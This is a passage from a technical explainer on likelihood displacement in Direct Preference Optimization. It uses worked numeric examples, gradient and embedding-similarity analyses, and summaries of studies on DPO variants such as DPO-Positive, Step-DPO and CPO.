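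Shao and colleagues also found that a $\gamma$ above 1, which gives later tokens more weight, did worse than DPO. This is weak evidence about the effect of token position, because the weights grow very large. At a $\gamma$ of 1.01, the five-hundredth token would count about 140 times as much as the first.

The best shape for the decay isn't settled either. Weights that decay as a power of token position raised Gemma's Arena-Hard score to 71.2%, compared with 66.4% for exponential decay, though the answers were longer.

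### How a growing margin can hide a loss

Both methods change which tokens count, but the loss still depends only on a difference between the two responses. In this example, $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference model gives each response a log-probability of −100.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −100 | −100 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Outcome A | −90 | −120 | 3 | 0.05 |
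| Outcome B | −110 | −140 | 3 | 0.05 |

DPO's loss is the same for both outcomes, even though the chosen response becomes 22,000 times more likely in A and 22,000 times less likely in B. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the second outcome likelihood displacement. It is benign if the lost probability goes to responses that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

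DPO's gradient pushes the chosen response up, so how can its probability fall? Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. A small DPO update moves the parameters along $g_w-g_l$, which changes the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to

$$g_w\cdot(g_w-g_l)=\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l$$

This is negative when the second term is larger than the first. For example, let $g_w=(1,1)$ and $g_l=(3,1)$. The update then lowers the chosen log-probability by 2 units and the rejected one by 6, so the gap grows by 4. The chosen log-probability falls only if the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected one is larger. *ChainPrune* (2026) calls this coupling gradient entanglement and connects it with the decline in reasoning it reports in models trained with DPO and SimPO to prefer shorter chains of reasoning.

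### Nearly identical pairs

DPO-Positive, a 2024 method by Pal and colleagues, addresses pairs whose wording differs in only a few places. For example, two solutions might differ in one digit and then continue in the same way. If the full stop has a probability of 0.98 after the correct "8" and 0.90 after the wrong "6", the slopes (one minus each probability) are 0.02 and 0.10. Training therefore pushes the second full stop's probability down five times as strongly as it pushes the first's up. If the network represents the two contexts almost identically, the stronger push makes the full stop less likely in both.

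Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, found that over 90% of the entries in $g_w-g_l$ were close to zero in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They attribute this cancellation to tokens that the two responses share. When they trained GPT-2 models on 1,000 pairs for 1,000 passes, the share of the total accumulated weight held by the top tenth of pairs rose from about 11% to between 40% and 44%. DPO therefore gives the most weight to pairs that are hard to separate. If these are also the most similar pairs, they are the ones most likely to cause displacement, but Sasaki and Sato did not test that.

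In experiments by Razin and colleagues, similar wording within a pair was a poor predictor of whether the preferred response would become less likely. They ranked UltraFeedback pairs by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, and trained on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The preferred responses became more likely in almost every group. Pairs that differ by a single digit could still cause a drop, since general chat data may contain few of them.

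### Similar representations and the wrong beneficiary

What did predict displacement was similarity inside the model. Before each token, the network summarises the text so far in a list of numbers called a hidden embedding. Write $h_w$ and $h_l$ for the sums of these embeddings over the chosen and rejected responses. The CHES score (centred hidden embedding similarity) is

$$h_w\cdot h_l-\|h_w\|^2$$

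This has the same form as the gradient calculation, with the sign reversed. Training on high-scoring pairs made chosen responses much less likely, while training on low-scoring pairs made them more likely. The ranking matched the size of the effect in all the models tested. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response.

Razin and colleagues also showed that displacement can occur even with short responses and few examples. They trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers, after supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

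| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Mostly forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes" and "Yeah", but also other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

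In a toy example, "Yes" can gain from a comparison between "No" and "Never". Suppose one internal number controls how affirmative the answer is, and it affects each word's score with a weight of 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Raising that number by 1 is one way to favour "No" over "Never", but it also favours "Yes" over both.

| | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
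| Change in score | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Probability after | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

The DPO loss has fallen because "No" has gone from 8.5 to 23 times as likely as "Never", but the answer with the opposite meaning has gained the most probability. This harm comes from parameters that several words share. If training could adjust each word's score separately, the chosen word would always become more likely.

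Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make two models refuse unsafe requests, training them on pairs of their own responses. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, prevented the drop. Adding a supervised term, which directly rewards a high probability for the chosen response, also prevented it but raised the refusal rate less. DPO-Positive is one of the methods that add such a term. However, the filter has to discard most of the pairs, because keeping more than 15% of them brought the problem back.

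### Do smaller units prevent the fall?

Using smaller units doesn't by itself stop the likelihood of preferred responses from falling. Autoregressive DPO applies a log-sigmoid at every position, but each one still depends on the difference between the preferred and rejected log-ratios. Suppose training lowers the probability of the "8" in the pens problem from 0.6 to 0.3 and that of the "6" from 0.1 to 0.01. The log-ratios are −0.69 and −2.30. With a $\beta$ of 1, the margin is 1.61 and the loss at this position falls from 0.69 to 0.18. But the model writes the correct digit half as often, and the chance that it writes something other than "8" or "6" rises from 0.3 to 0.69.

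The finer loss restricts where log-probabilities can fall, because when a chosen token's log-probability falls, the loss at that position rises unless the paired token's falls more. It does not restrict how far both can fall together. The wider gap between log-probabilities that Oi and colleagues reported is consistent with the chosen response becoming either more or less likely, because a gap can widen while both sides fall.

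Step-DPO also does not guarantee that the preferred step becomes more likely. Xu and colleagues describe its aim as maximising the probability of the correct next step, but the loss only requires that probability to rise relative to the wrong step's. Because the two continuations share a prefix, the loss does not directly lower the probability of earlier correct steps, and the text it compares is short. However, two continuations of the same prefix by the same model are likely to have similar internal representations, which Razin and colleagues warn can cause displacement. Step-DPO could therefore cause more displacement per token than DPO, even if it affects fewer tokens.

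Measurements from step-level training don't settle this. In *Self-Explore* (2024), which uses step-level labels for mathematics, the chosen text's reward quickly exceeded the rejected text's, and the share of pairs ranked correctly approached 100%. These results only compare the two texts, so the probabilities of both could have fallen. A useful test would run DPO and Step-DPO on the same problems and track the absolute log-probability of the correct step, along with where any lost probability goes.

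### DPO's failure conditions in 2026

A model can also reduce the DPO loss while still preferring the rejected response. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, analyse when this happens. Write $\delta$ for the chosen response's log-probability minus the rejected one's, and $\Delta r$ for the difference in their rewards. The RLHF optimum satisfies

$$\delta^*=\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}+\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

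Suppose the reference model makes the rejected response 148 times as likely as the chosen one, so that $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is −5. With a reward difference of 1.5 and a $\beta$ of 1, $\delta^*$ is −3.5, and the optimal model still makes the rejected response 33 times as likely. Its DPO margin is 1.5, and the loss is only 0.20.

If the verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry model and the network can fit them, DPO's loss is lowest at RLHF's optimal $\delta^*$, whatever its sign. Yang and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the two methods are equivalent only when $\delta^*$ is positive for every pair. In the example, both methods keep the wrong order because their shared objective penalises departures from a bad reference model.

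They also argue that weak gradients can trap DPO in this region. How weak the gradients get depends on $\beta$. When the two responses in the example become equally likely, a $\beta$ of 1 gives a margin of 5 and a weight of 0.007, while a $\beta$ of 0.1 gives a margin of 0.5 and a weight of 0.38.

Their remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), subtracts an extra amount from the margin, so the chosen response must gain more before the updates weaken. In the main version, this amount is a constant times $1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^w\mid x)+1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^l\mid x)$. For a response with a log-probability of −100, the corresponding fraction is about $10^{43}$, so the formula is hard to apply literally to ordinary responses. A second version avoids this problem by calculating the amount from $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

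On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO scored 32.6% on Arena-Hard, compared with 28.9% for DPO and 30.0% for SimPO. On AlpacaEval 2, its length-controlled score was 1.5 points higher than DPO's. But both versions still depend only on $\delta$, so they can rank the responses correctly even as the chosen one becomes less likely.

Displacement remains an open problem. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still calls it a critical issue for DPO and its variants. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) distinguishes a fall in the likelihood of both the preferred and rejected responses from two related patterns. In one, probability concentrates on outputs the model was already confident about, and in the other, text that was already unlikely becomes disproportionately less likely. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tries to solve the problem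 by changing the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

*ACPO* (2026) treats the chosen and rejected responses asymmetrically when training models that handle both images and text. With ordinary DPO, the chosen response's log-ratio rose briefly and then declined, and the rejected response's also fell. With ACPO, the chosen response's log-ratio rose and then held steady, and most of the downward pressure was on the rejected response.
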